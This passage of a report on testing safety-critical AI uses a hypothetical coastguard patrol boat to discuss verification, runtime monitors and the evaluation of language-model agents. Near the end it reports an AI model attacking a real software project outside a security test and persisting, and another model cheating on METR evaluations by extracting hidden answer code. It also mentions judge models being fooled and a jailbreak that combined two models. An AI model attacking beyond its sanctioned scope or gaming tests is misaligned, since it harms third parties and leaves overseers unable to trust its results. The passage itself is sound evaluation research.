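The case provides little evidence about causes. Wong and colleagues suggest in the 2026 study that three things may have hurt the first version: labels that did not match clinical practice, the use of antibiotic orders as an input (doctors already suspect infection when they place them), and poor transfer between hospitals. The model is proprietary, so outsiders could measure its errors but could not retrain it with one of these faults removed. Epic then changed several things at once. All four health systems also adjusted the new version to their own patients before switching it on, so the study cannot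 show how much of the gain came from that adjustment. A hospital could find out by running an unadjusted copy silently alongside the adjusted one, as these hospitals did with the old version.

### The experiment one would want

A hypothetical experiment on the patrol boat shows how a developer could separate such causes. The developer prepares three training sets of 100,000 pictures each. Set A contains only ordinary pictures. Set B replaces 10,000 of them with real pictures of foggy nights, and set C replaces 10,000 with synthetic pictures of foggy nights. Because all three sets are the same size, any difference in the results comes from the kind of picture, not the number.

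The developer trains five copies on each set with different seeds. The coastguard then tries each of the 15 detectors in nine conditions, made up of three levels of light and three of visibility, with 30 live encounters in each. That makes 3 × 5 × 9 × 30 = 4,050 encounters, or 405 days at sea at ten a day, if the weather obliges. Engineers call this a factorial experiment, because it combines every level of each factor with every level of the others. On foggy nights, the number of encounters out of 30 in which the boat kept its distance might be:

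| Training set | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary pictures | 12 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 50% |
| B: with real fog | 27 | 25 | 29 | 26 | 28 | 90% |
| C: with synthetic fog | 27 | 18 | 28 | 15 | 26 | 76% |

Real fog pictures help every copy. Synthetic ones help three copies about as much as real ones do, and the other two hardly at all. If all five copies of C were equally good, chance would give a standard deviation of about 2.3 encounters between them, but the observed figure is 5.9. Evidently the synthetic pictures don't fully determine what a copy learns. Perhaps some copies learned the outline of a hull and others learned a quirk of the software that drew the fog.

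A developer who trained only one copy per set would have missed this. Synthetic fog looks as good as real fog with copy 3 (28 against 29) but worse than no fog with copy 4 (15 against 18). The developer could have reported either result as a finding about synthetic data.

The fog pictures replaced ordinary ones, so they may have made the boat worse in the other eight conditions. The coastguard tests those conditions too, but even this large experiment can miss small drops in performance. With 150 encounters per condition for each training set and a normal success rate of 90 per cent, the coastguard has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a drop of about ten percentage points, and a lower chance of noticing a smaller one.

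With fewer places to test, the coastguard loses particular conclusions.

| What is available | What the coastguard can still learn | What it can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded encounters only | Which detectors spot the craft in the recordings | Whether the boat turns in time, and how skippers respond when it does |
| One harbour | Which training set works best there | Whether the result holds elsewhere, or the detectors have learned the local shoreline |
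| Clear weather only | Whether the fog pictures harm ordinary patrols | Whether they help in fog, which was the purpose |
| Real fog pictures from a single vessel | Whether adding those pictures helps | Whether the fog or that vessel's camera made the difference |

The problem in the last row is easy to miss. The coastguard planned to collect its foggy encounters from the harbour pilots' launch, whose camera may sit higher than the patrol boat's. If so, set B would differ from set A in camera height as well as fog. To separate their effects, the developer needs a fourth training set with clear-weather pictures from the launch, which adds 1,350 encounters.

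All 15 detectors can run on the same camera feed at once, as long as they don't steer the launch, so 270 encounters are enough instead of 4,050. The launch meets about 200 small craft a year on foggy nights, so the 30 encounters for that condition would take around two months, compared with more than two years if the detectors were tested one at a time. Running them together also makes the comparison fairer, since every detector is tested on the same kayaks. But this approach covers detection only, and adding a second harbour doubles the work either way.

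Training 15 small detectors takes far fewer resources than spending months at sea. The shortage of test environments therefore limits both the approval of finished products and research into which data produce which behaviour, so each developer goes on guessing which data to collect.

### Held-out operational datasets

The nearest substitute for live trials is a held-out set of operational data that the developers never see. Its value depends on how the testers divide the data. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if the testers assign frames at random, the detector will have trained on near-copies of the test images. The testers should instead hold back whole days, vessels and harbours.

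This method has worked outside the laboratory. The 2021 sepsis study used stored records that Epic had not chosen, and found a weakness that Epic's own figures did not show. Frequent reuse of the same test data may be less dangerous than people fear, since years of competition on ImageNet did not disrupt the ranking of models. But a contractor whose payment depends on the score has a stronger motive to tune a system to the test than the ImageNet researchers had, so testers would be wise to limit the number of attempts and regularly replace part of the data.

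The National Academies found in 2025 that only a handful of safety-critical applications had public datasets of this kind. They called for datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm a failure would cause in each. Developers would then have to keep the total risk acceptable across a range of scenario frequencies. A detector that works well only in harbours with little fog would fail this test, even if its average performance in the first harbour was excellent.

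### Synthetic data

Synthetic images can show situations that nobody has photographed, and they come with correct labels. Self-driving car developers use them routinely. In their 2023 report for the Air Force, the National Academies describe how these companies simulate rare cases and retrain their models on them. Some companies also save real recordings mainly from moments when the model and the human driver disagreed, which leaves much less data to sort and label. The committee wanted the Air Force to build similar tools, but noted that its aircraft would first need equipment to record usable data and send it back.

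This is good evidence that large companies find synthetic data worth paying for, but it does not measure how much the data improved behaviour on the road, since the same companies also collect enormous amounts of data from real driving. The coastguard can at least insist on a test with real pictures. If the training and test pictures come from the same software, the test is again a held-out sample from the same source, and the two weak copies of set C would pass it.

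### Tracing behaviour to training examples

When a detector reports a kayak where there is only a wave, an engineer would want to know which training pictures were responsible. A picture's influence is the difference in results between a model trained with it and one trained without it. Retraining for every picture takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the influence from the trained model by calculating how a small training step on that picture would change the model's answer.

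Variation between random seeds complicates even a direct comparison of models trained with and without particular data. The copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images. If removing 500 mislabelled pictures raised accuracy on such images by one point, an engineer would need about 90 copies trained with the bad pictures and 90 without them for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. On ordinary pictures, where the copies hardly differed, one copy of each would be enough. Tracing behaviour to training data is therefore harder for unusual conditions than for those the standard test already measures.

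The National Academies compare tracing methods to programmers' debuggers, but add that the methods take a lot of labour and do not yet work at scale. The problem also affects security. A webinar on Pentagon test guidance, hosted by the US defence information centre CSIAC (2025), lists the difficulty of finding the effects of corrupted training data among the reasons AI needs its own test guidebook. In practice, tracing is most useful for identifying training examples that may be causing a fault. If it points to 40 pictures of waves labelled "kayak", somebody can check them, correct the labels, retrain several copies of the model and see whether the false reports stop.

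### Predicting performance from the data mixture

Developers of language models often train small models on several mixtures of data, fit a curve to the results, and use it to choose the mixture for a large model. The developer of the coastguard's detector could try the same. Suppose the detector misses 20 per cent of craft in recorded fog when 1 per cent of the training pictures show fog, and 10 per cent when 4 per cent do. A curve in which the miss rate halves each time the share of fog quadruples fits both results, and predicts a miss rate of 5 per cent when the share is 16 per cent.

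Such a curve would save the developer many training runs, but it describes average error on stored data similar to the data used to fit it. The developer's fog recordings come from one harbour, and the curve cannot show whether it would hold in another. It also cannot predict the spread between copies, which was the main finding about set C. The usual evidence for these laws is that they predict the error of larger models on stored text, which is quite different from a live trial.

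The coastguard could test the prediction cheaply. The developer writes down the expected miss rate for foggy nights before the launch goes out, and the crew then collects 100 encounters. If the true rate is 5 per cent, as predicted, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that the detector will miss ten or more craft. Ten or more misses would therefore be good evidence that the curve from the recordings does not hold in the harbour.

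## Proof, runtime safeguards and the verification research still needed

Recordings from the pilots' launch test the patrol boat's detector only on the pictures that the cameras happened to take. Formal verification of a neural network covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the engineer tries to prove that

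f(x) is in Y for every x in X

A verification tool may find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time without finding either. A counterexample is an input in X with an unacceptable output, and it gives the engineer a fault to reproduce and repair.

### A proof about two pixels

Suppose a tiny network decides whether a craft is present from the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, x1 and x2. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and open water measures 0.5. The network has two neurons, each of which calculates a sum and replaces any negative result with zero, as neurons in many real networks do:

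A = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

B = max(0, x1 − x2)

The network adds A and B and reports a craft if the total exceeds 0.25. Camera noise can change each pixel by up to 0.1, so on open water both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The engineer wants to prove that noise alone never causes a report.

The simplest method bounds one layer at a time. The sum inside A lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so A lies between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of B, so the total is at most 0.4. This bound is above 0.25, so the proof fails, even though the true total never exceeds 0.25. The bound is loose because it allows A and B to reach 0.2 at the same time, whereas A reaches 0.2 only when both pixels are at 0.6, and B only when x1 is at 0.6 and x2 is at 0.4.

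A better method tracks the inputs the neurons share. For any sum z between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1. Applying this bound to both neurons and adding the results gives x1 − 0.3, because x2 cancels out. The total is therefore at most 0.3, which is closer but still not enough.

The engineer can now split the problem according to which neurons are at zero.

| Case | Total | Highest value |
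|---|---|---|
| A is zero | B | 0.2 |
| A is positive, B is zero | x1 + x2 − 1 | 0.2 |
| A and B are both positive | 2 × x1 − 1 | 0.2 |

The total is below 0.25 in every case, which completes the proof.

Splitting takes far more computation in larger networks. With 50 neurons that could each be either zero or positive, there are up to 2^50 cases, and a computer checking a million a second would need 36 years to check them all. Tools avoid much of this work because one bound can settle a whole group of cases, as it did here when A was zero. But the National Academies note that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of successive splits the tool needs.

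A larger set of inputs also leaves more neurons whose sums could be either positive or negative. If a neuron's sum is normally 0.3 and noise changes it by at most 0.2, the sum stays positive and the neuron needs no splitting. If the noise doubles, the sum can fall below zero, and the tool may have to examine both cases. The problem is worse in deeper networks because each layer's bounds are calculated from the loose bounds of the layer before.

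### What the tools could prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools handled 3,373 problems in the main track. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. These examples show the range of networks:

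| Task | Parameters | Inputs that the proof must cover | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 116 seconds |
| Recognising objects with a small vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | A tiny picture, with each colour value changed by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
| Recognising 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | Small changes to a low-resolution picture | 100 seconds |
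| Recognising objects in ordinary photographs | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture | 20 minutes on average |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. An engineer with a new network should not expect the same success rate, because the entrants voted on which sets of problems to include in the main track, and some contributors had filtered their problems by difficulty.

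The competition is attracting more entrants. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams, and eleven entered in 2026. But the largest network, with 138 million parameters, dates from the 2022 competition. In 2025 the National Academies judged that verification was orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and saw no feasible way to scale existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, such as large language models.

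Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. The competition's hardest new image problems came from networks trained this way, each for a particular size of change to the input.

| Pictures and permitted change | Correct on unaltered pictures | Provably correct under every permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 2/255 per colour value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
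| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, up to 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures right, but a user who wanted proof against a change of 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness scale, would have to accept a network that misclassifies more than 40 per cent of unaltered pictures. Proof can also be slow. With 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 5 per cent of 60,000 problems undecided across six such networks, and 14 per cent for the worst network.

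Verification tools contain bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the tool in fourth place had 94. The organisers often don't know the right answer in advance, so they may discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. Their long-term aim is to require proofs that a separate program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, strengthens the case for requiring such proofs. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It had no wrong answers on record, but few people would want to rely on such a tool for an aircraft without a separate check.

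A proof may also fail to hold on a real computer, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. An output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it, depending on the software that runs the network.

The 2026 competition introduced a format for properties that involve more than one network. An engineer could use it after retraining to check whether the new version gives the same answers as the old one for every input in a set.

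### Why a proof about pixels does not cover fog

For image networks, the input set usually consists of one recorded picture and every picture that differs from it by no more than a fixed amount at each pixel. This reasonably describes camera noise, or an attacker's changes that are too small to notice.

Fog changes a picture much more than the 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 proofs. A dark hull might have a brightness of 0.2 against water at 0.6, and fog might raise the hull to 0.55, a change of 89/255. The engineer cannot simply widen the set to 89/255, because each pixel could then change independently by that amount, and the set would include pictures in which the hull and the water have the same brightness. No detector could find the craft in those pictures, so the statement to be proved would be false.

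Movement causes a similar problem. One set of competition problems, based on indoor robots, covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A half-metre wave lifts the patrol boat's camera 50,000 times as far.

The National Academies suggest training a generative model to reproduce changes such as weather, then verifying the detector on the images the model generates. The verification then covers variations in a few controls, such as fog density, instead of in thousands of pixels. The competition already includes a simple version, in which a generator slants handwritten digits and the tool must prove that a classifier still reads them correctly. With a good enough generator, an engineer might prove that the boat's detector finds a particular kayak at every visibility from 200 metres to 1 kilometre.

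Such a proof would apply only to the fog that the generator produces, and the coastguard would need recordings from foggy nights to check the generator.

Proof is more practical when a few numbers describe the whole input. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, argues that the strictest level of aircraft certification is achievable for small networks with a few well-defined sensor readings, but not yet for networks that process images. In one analysis, a verification tool confirmed that a collision-avoidance network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but showed that the network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

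A proof can also cover a whole encounter. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, bounded a network's advice and then calculated every way an encounter could unfold, given assumed limits on how aircraft move. Some networks were proved safe under those limits, but unsafe encounters could occur under looser ones.

The coastguard could use the same approach for the boat's steering software, which takes the distance, bearing and speed of nearby craft as inputs. An engineer might prove that the boat stays at least 100 metres away from any craft whose position the detector reports to within 10 metres. The detector would still need live trials, but the testers would know how accurate it has to be.

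### Runtime assurance on the patrol boat

Runtime assurance limits the harm a complex component can do without proving the component correct. A simple, trusted monitor checks whether the system is about to leave safe limits and, if so, switches to a fallback. On the patrol boat, the monitor measures the distance to the nearest craft ahead and triggers an emergency stop if the boat gets too close.

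The boat travels at 10 metres a second. The monitor needs 2 seconds to detect the danger and switch, and the boat needs another 40 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore act at

10 × 2 + 40 = 60 metres

This is enough only if the other craft is stationary. If the boat slows down at a steady rate, the last 40 metres take 8 seconds, so the whole manoeuvre takes 10. A skiff approaching at 5 metres a second would cover 50 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to act at 110 metres. If the boat were travelling at only 5 metres a second, with the same braking, it could stop for a stationary craft within 20 metres.

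The radar's distance readings also contain errors, so the monitor needs a margin. If testers record 99 errors and use the largest as the margin, the chance that the next error exceeds it is at most one in 100. This holds only if the next error arises in the same conditions as the first 99, so a margin measured on a calm day may be too small in a rough sea.

An emergency stop at 60 metres prevents a collision, but the learned software still has to meet the requirement to stay 100 metres away.

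| What the coastguard must trust | How it could fail | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's software | An error in the distance rule | A proof, which is feasible because the rule is short |
| Its sensors | The radar loses a plastic kayak among the waves | Trials with real kayaks in rough water |
| The switch | A frozen computer keeps control of the engine | Deliberate faults on a hardware rig |
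| The fallback | The boat stops in the path of a ferry | Stopping trials, traffic records and advice from harbour pilots |

Running the monitor separately from the software it supervises reduces the risk in the third row. Ancel (2024) describes drone flight tests for NASA that used this arrangement. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a proposed flight test of a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation. The plan adds a human safety pilot who can take control from both the network and its safeguards. It also limits flights to daylight and calls for testing the safeguards with both a scripted controller and the network.

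False alarms reduce the boat's patrol time. If waves trigger one unnecessary stop an hour at the 60-metre setting, and each stop lasts five minutes, the boat loses 8 per cent of that time. At 110 metres, the monitor covers about 3.4 times the area, so it might trigger 3.4 unnecessary stops an hour and lose 28 per cent. The coastguard could accept the loss, buy a better radar or slow the boat down in traffic. If it does none of these, operators will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

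### A flight test on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a runtime safeguard on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

The safeguard avoids an abrupt switch by mixing two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

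The backup command steers the aircraft through a level 180-degree turn. The software continually predicts whether that turn would keep the aircraft within its limits, and how much room would be left. With plenty of room, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. As the room runs out, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over.

The aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling, and inside its permitted airspace even when the pilot rolled towards the boundary. The g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The software limited the g-force it commanded, but its simplified model of the controls did not account for the aircraft overshooting the command. The safeguard also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

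Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points. Even if the tests had been randomly sampled from service, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above 19 per cent by the trial-count formula. The tests were scripted attempts to defeat the safeguard, so they are good evidence that it works in those situations but a poor basis for estimating a failure rate.

The test was also easier than the patrol boat's task because the limits were fixed numbers set in the software beforehand, whereas the boat's monitor has to find a moving kayak. The supervised pilot was a human rather than a neural network, although the method would work with either. The lead researcher runs a company that develops this kind of technology, so independent replication would be valuable.

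Others have put safeguards around learned components. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that, in a Collins demonstration, runtime assurance kept an aircraft taxiing system safe despite defects in its neural network. His 2023 presentation describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with a deliberately defective network, but gives no failure rates.

### Ten research needs

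The National Academies' 2025 research agenda lists ten gaps between machine learning and safety engineering. It describes what is needed but sets no targets, so the right-hand column below gives a suggested result that would count as progress on each gap.

| Need | What would count as progress |
|---|---|
| Tools for specifying what data to collect, and collecting it | A developer lists the conditions to record in a new harbour, and a year of patrols reveals few omissions |
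| Public datasets for safety-critical tasks | Several laboratories test detectors on the same scenarios, each with a stated level of harm |
| Learning methods that cope with changing conditions | Risk stays below the limit when fog becomes four times as common, without the boat stopping constantly |
| Ways to prevent or detect shortcuts | Testers find a shortcut that somebody else planted in the data, without being told what it is |
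| Explanations that work at scale | An engineer traces a fault to 500 bad labels in a day, after checking only a small part of the data |
| Ways to express uncertainty about complex predictions | One method covers the possible paths of several craft at once |
| Calibration of that uncertainty | Regions meant to contain the true path 90 per cent of the time do so in a harbour the developer has never visited |
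| Verification that scales, and new approaches | A tool proves a property of a full-size detector under realistic weather changes, and another program checks the proof |
| Evaluation of whole systems throughout their lives | Results from trials predict how the boat performs in service, including after an update |
| Measures and safeguards for particular tasks | A measure taken before fielding predicts near misses in each type of encounter |

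Verification attracts much of the mathematical work, but research on evaluating whole systems deserves at least as much money. The National Academies consider methods for evaluating complete systems in their real surroundings largely undeveloped. Faster verification tools would allow proofs about larger networks, but those proofs would still be about pixel values unless researchers also found a better way to describe real conditions such as fog.

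Most of the results in the right-hand column require realistic data or a realistic place to test. The National Academies acknowledge that collecting data safely may require special test ranges or highly realistic simulations.

### Public programmes on guarantees

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is funding work on several of these needs. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) presents a two-year programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit logical rules. Grosof lists lower testing costs among the possible benefits.

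In CLARA's first phase, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. The combined system must support its answers with automatic proofs and make no more errors than the best existing system. The time it takes to reach an answer must not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The second phase adds another kind of machine learning and extends the time requirement to training. A separate evaluation group sets the scenarios, so teams cannot choose only the ones that suit them.

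One of Grosof's examples is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Automated reasoning could prove that the system applied the rule correctly to the objects it had identified. If the image recognition missed the bus, the proof would still be valid and the system could still attack. CLARA's measure of overall reliability, which counts correct decisions, including those on unusual cases, is therefore at least as important as its requirement for proofs.

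DARPA's *AIQ* (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) programme is testing whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee when a generative AI system will or will not show a capability. DARPA criticises current evaluations for resembling quizzes, because a system that answers a question correctly may fail a reworded version. According to *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, an account by the contractor Kitware, some teams develop the theories while Kitware builds tools to evaluate them. A convincing result would be a theory that predicts a model's error rate on a new task before anyone runs the test.

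In the United Kingdom, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its *Safeguarded AI* programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the original aim was to build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify its safety. ARIA says it had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA (2025) explains that it stopped the selection because it expected advanced commercial models to supply many of those capabilities anyway. Since May 2026, ARIA has concentrated on verification tools and cybersecurity. Proof suits this work better than it suits recognising a kayak in a foggy harbour, because engineers can specify what a program should do much more precisely than what a kayak looks like.

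### Whether proof and monitors can replace testing

Supporters of proof point to the limits of testing. Julian notes that simulations cover a finite number of encounters and so cannot guarantee what a network will do in all of them. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* goes further and argues that aircraft networks cannot be certified unless engineers can exhaustively verify that they are safe. Runtime monitors offer engineers a way to use components that nobody can verify. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the surrounding architecture prevents this from affecting safety.

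The case for a proven runtime monitor is strongest for very rare failures, which no practical number of trials can measure. A monitor that doesn't depend on the detector also makes retraining easier, because the monitor needs no new proof when the detector changes.

Sceptics reply that a guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. Julian's proofs depend on assumptions about how aircraft move, and the F-16 exceeded its g-limit because the model of its controls was too simple. The National Academies warn that additional safeguards may not fully compensate for a learned component that gets worse or fails to recognise what it encounters. Field data are needed to check whether the assumptions hold.

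Adding a monitor to the patrol boat seems to reduce the testing needed to confirm a collision rate below one in 10,000, which would otherwise take 30,000 collision-free encounters. If the main software lets the boat get too close in at most one encounter in 100, and the monitor fails to stop it in at most one in 100 of those cases, the collision rate is at most one in 10,000. Confirming each of those two limits takes only 299 trials without a failure.

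The shortcut doesn't work if the main software and the monitor tend to fail together, so the monitor's 299 trials have to be encounters in which the main software has already failed. If the main software fails once in 100 encounters, the coastguard would need about 29,900 ordinary encounters to see 299 such failures, which is about as many as it would need without the shortcut.

Testers can instead create the cases on a range by switching off the main software and driving the boat at remote-controlled kayaks. At five minutes each, 299 runs would take about 25 hours. This saves a lot of time, but the results are useful only if the staged encounters resemble the ones in which the software really fails. The coastguard can check that by recording every close approach during harbour trials and recreating the conditions on the range, starting with the roughest.

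## Testing AI agents built on language models

An AI agent produces a sequence of actions, whereas the patrol boat's detector gives one answer for each picture, which a tester can mark right or wrong. Suppose the coastguard uses an agent to plan the search for a missing dinghy. The agent reads the distress call, looks up the tide, requests radar tracks, estimates where the dinghy has drifted and assigns boats to search areas. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, so two runs from the same call may differ and both be good.

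Testers have to judge the agent's whole sequence of actions, which researchers call a trajectory. For example, an agent planning a sea rescue may produce a sensible final plan but divert a lifeboat from another rescue to carry it out. A tester who checked only the plan would miss this.

### Reliability over many steps

If a task needs n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right completes a 50-step task with probability

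0.99^50 = 0.605

or about 60 per cent.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

In practice the steps are not independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If it repairs half of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent, and it completes 78 per cent of 50-step tasks.

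A mistake in one step can also carry through to later steps. If the agent misreads the time of the distress call, it looks up the wrong tide, calculates the drift correctly from that tide, and sends the boats to the wrong place. A tester who checked each step only against its own input would find one error in 50 steps, but the search would still fail.

An agent's average reliability per step is a poor guide to how often it completes a whole task without a mistake. If the average is 99 per cent over 50 steps, the share of runs without a mistake can be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no run contains more than one mistake, to 99 per cent, if 1 per cent of runs fail at every step and the rest contain no mistakes. Testers have to run whole tasks to find out where in that range an agent lies.

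A safeguard that works at the start of an agent's task may fail later, as a replay experiment by Anthropic, a US AI developer, shows. In a security test in July 2026, its model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside the exercise. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic then restarted the model from different points in the record. When replays began before the attack, adding a warning about harm to real people reduced the share in which the model attacked from 83 to 13 per cent. When they began during the attack, the model stopped unprompted in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the people were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the model treated its own progress notes as confirmation that its plan was sound. The experiment covers one incident.

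### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 established testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by US, British and NATO bodies, and identified eight underlying assumptions about the system under test that agents weaken. They chose command and control, the work of directing forces on a mission, because armed forces are already buying agents for it. In June 2026, for example, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

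The eight assumptions fall into four groups.

| Group | What established tests assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe in advance what the system may do, what inputs it will receive and what it will connect to |
| Stability | Repeated runs are comparable, results stay valid until somebody changes the system, and its objective stays fixed |
| Composability | The way parts behave separately is a good guide to how they behave together |
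| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it |

Specifiability is a problem for an agent that reallocates military units. The agent might propose moving a maintenance unit, or moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before it starts. A conventional test plan could put both proposals in one class, "reassign a unit", and test only one example. If that example was the maintenance unit, the testers would learn nothing about the dangerous proposal.

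Inputs are also hard to specify. For example, an agent that tracks ships for a naval task group decides which sensors to query. If testers switch off one radar, the agent may also consult different sources, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the missing radar.

The ship-tracking agent also lacks stability. It carries its picture from one watch to the next, including its own inferences, which it does not label. After a month in service it may behave quite differently from the agent that passed the test, even though nobody has changed the software, so a rule that requires new tests after each software update would not trigger a retest. Objectives can shift too. When an agent reorders a commander's priorities, an observer may be unable to tell whether it responded to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

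Composability can fail when several agents divide up a plan. One might plan supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance. Each plan can be sound on its own, but the plans may assume different positions for the same troops, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3 per cent of harmful requests, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The attacker deliberately exploited the combination, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a planning team would fail, but the experiment does show that testing each model separately is not enough.

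How well an operator can supervise an agent depends on the operator's workload. If the unit-allocation agent makes 60 proposals an hour and an officer needs two minutes to check each one, half go unchecked. Testers can't detect this problem from the approval rate, because it rises both when the agent improves and when the officer stops checking.

Richard and colleagues identify supervisability as a problem but do not assess how to solve it. Assessing solutions would require experiments with human operators, which their review does not cover, and a measured baseline of the agent's performance, which is needed to tell whether an operator trusts it too much. This is a large gap, because governments often promise human oversight when they announce such systems, and without these measurements the only evidence of oversight is that an operator is present.

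The review is a useful guide to where test arguments may break down, but Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from documents and did not test any agents. They also could not see classified work. Some of the problems are familiar from human organisations. Two staffs given the same problem will write different plans, so a fair test would measure that variation too. However, armed forces have far more experience of how staff officers err than of how agents do.

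### What testers can still claim

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable for command and control". They derive ten narrower claims that could go into an assurance case if the methods mature. These claims cover every group except supervisability. The four types of claim that look most promising are shown here for the search-planning agent.

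| Claim | For the coastguard's agent | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works in a stated role and conditions | It proposes searches within 20 miles of the harbour, and an officer approves them | In war, an enemy can create conditions that nobody listed |
| Testers can recognise a bad trajectory even if the result looks good | A run fails if the agent took a lifeboat from another rescue | Long trajectories take a lot of expert time to review |
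| Software checks critical actions before they happen | The agent cannot send an order to a vessel without approval | A precise rule can cover orders, but not "choose a sensible search area" |
| Variation between runs stays within measured limits | In 19 runs out of 20, the proposed areas overlap by at least 80 per cent | A good average can hide a few calls where the plans vary wildly |

The claim about software checks is the closest to current engineering practice, because such checks resemble the boat's simple monitor. A program can check whether an officer has approved an order without any information about tides.

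Reviewing trajectories is harder. Testers increasingly use another language model to judge them, which is much cheaper than using experts. But Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewording the marking instructions, without changing their meaning, changed the verdicts. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions increased the judges' false positives by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploration and to choosing which runs people should examine than to certification.

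### How the rules of a test change the score

Even a test with clear tasks can give very different results depending on how the testers calculate them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates an agent's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

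In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it treated runs with cheating.

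| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

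Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure suits a buyer who needs honest work, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a bug as equivalent to days of skilled programming. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the top of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would have taken a person eight hours or more.

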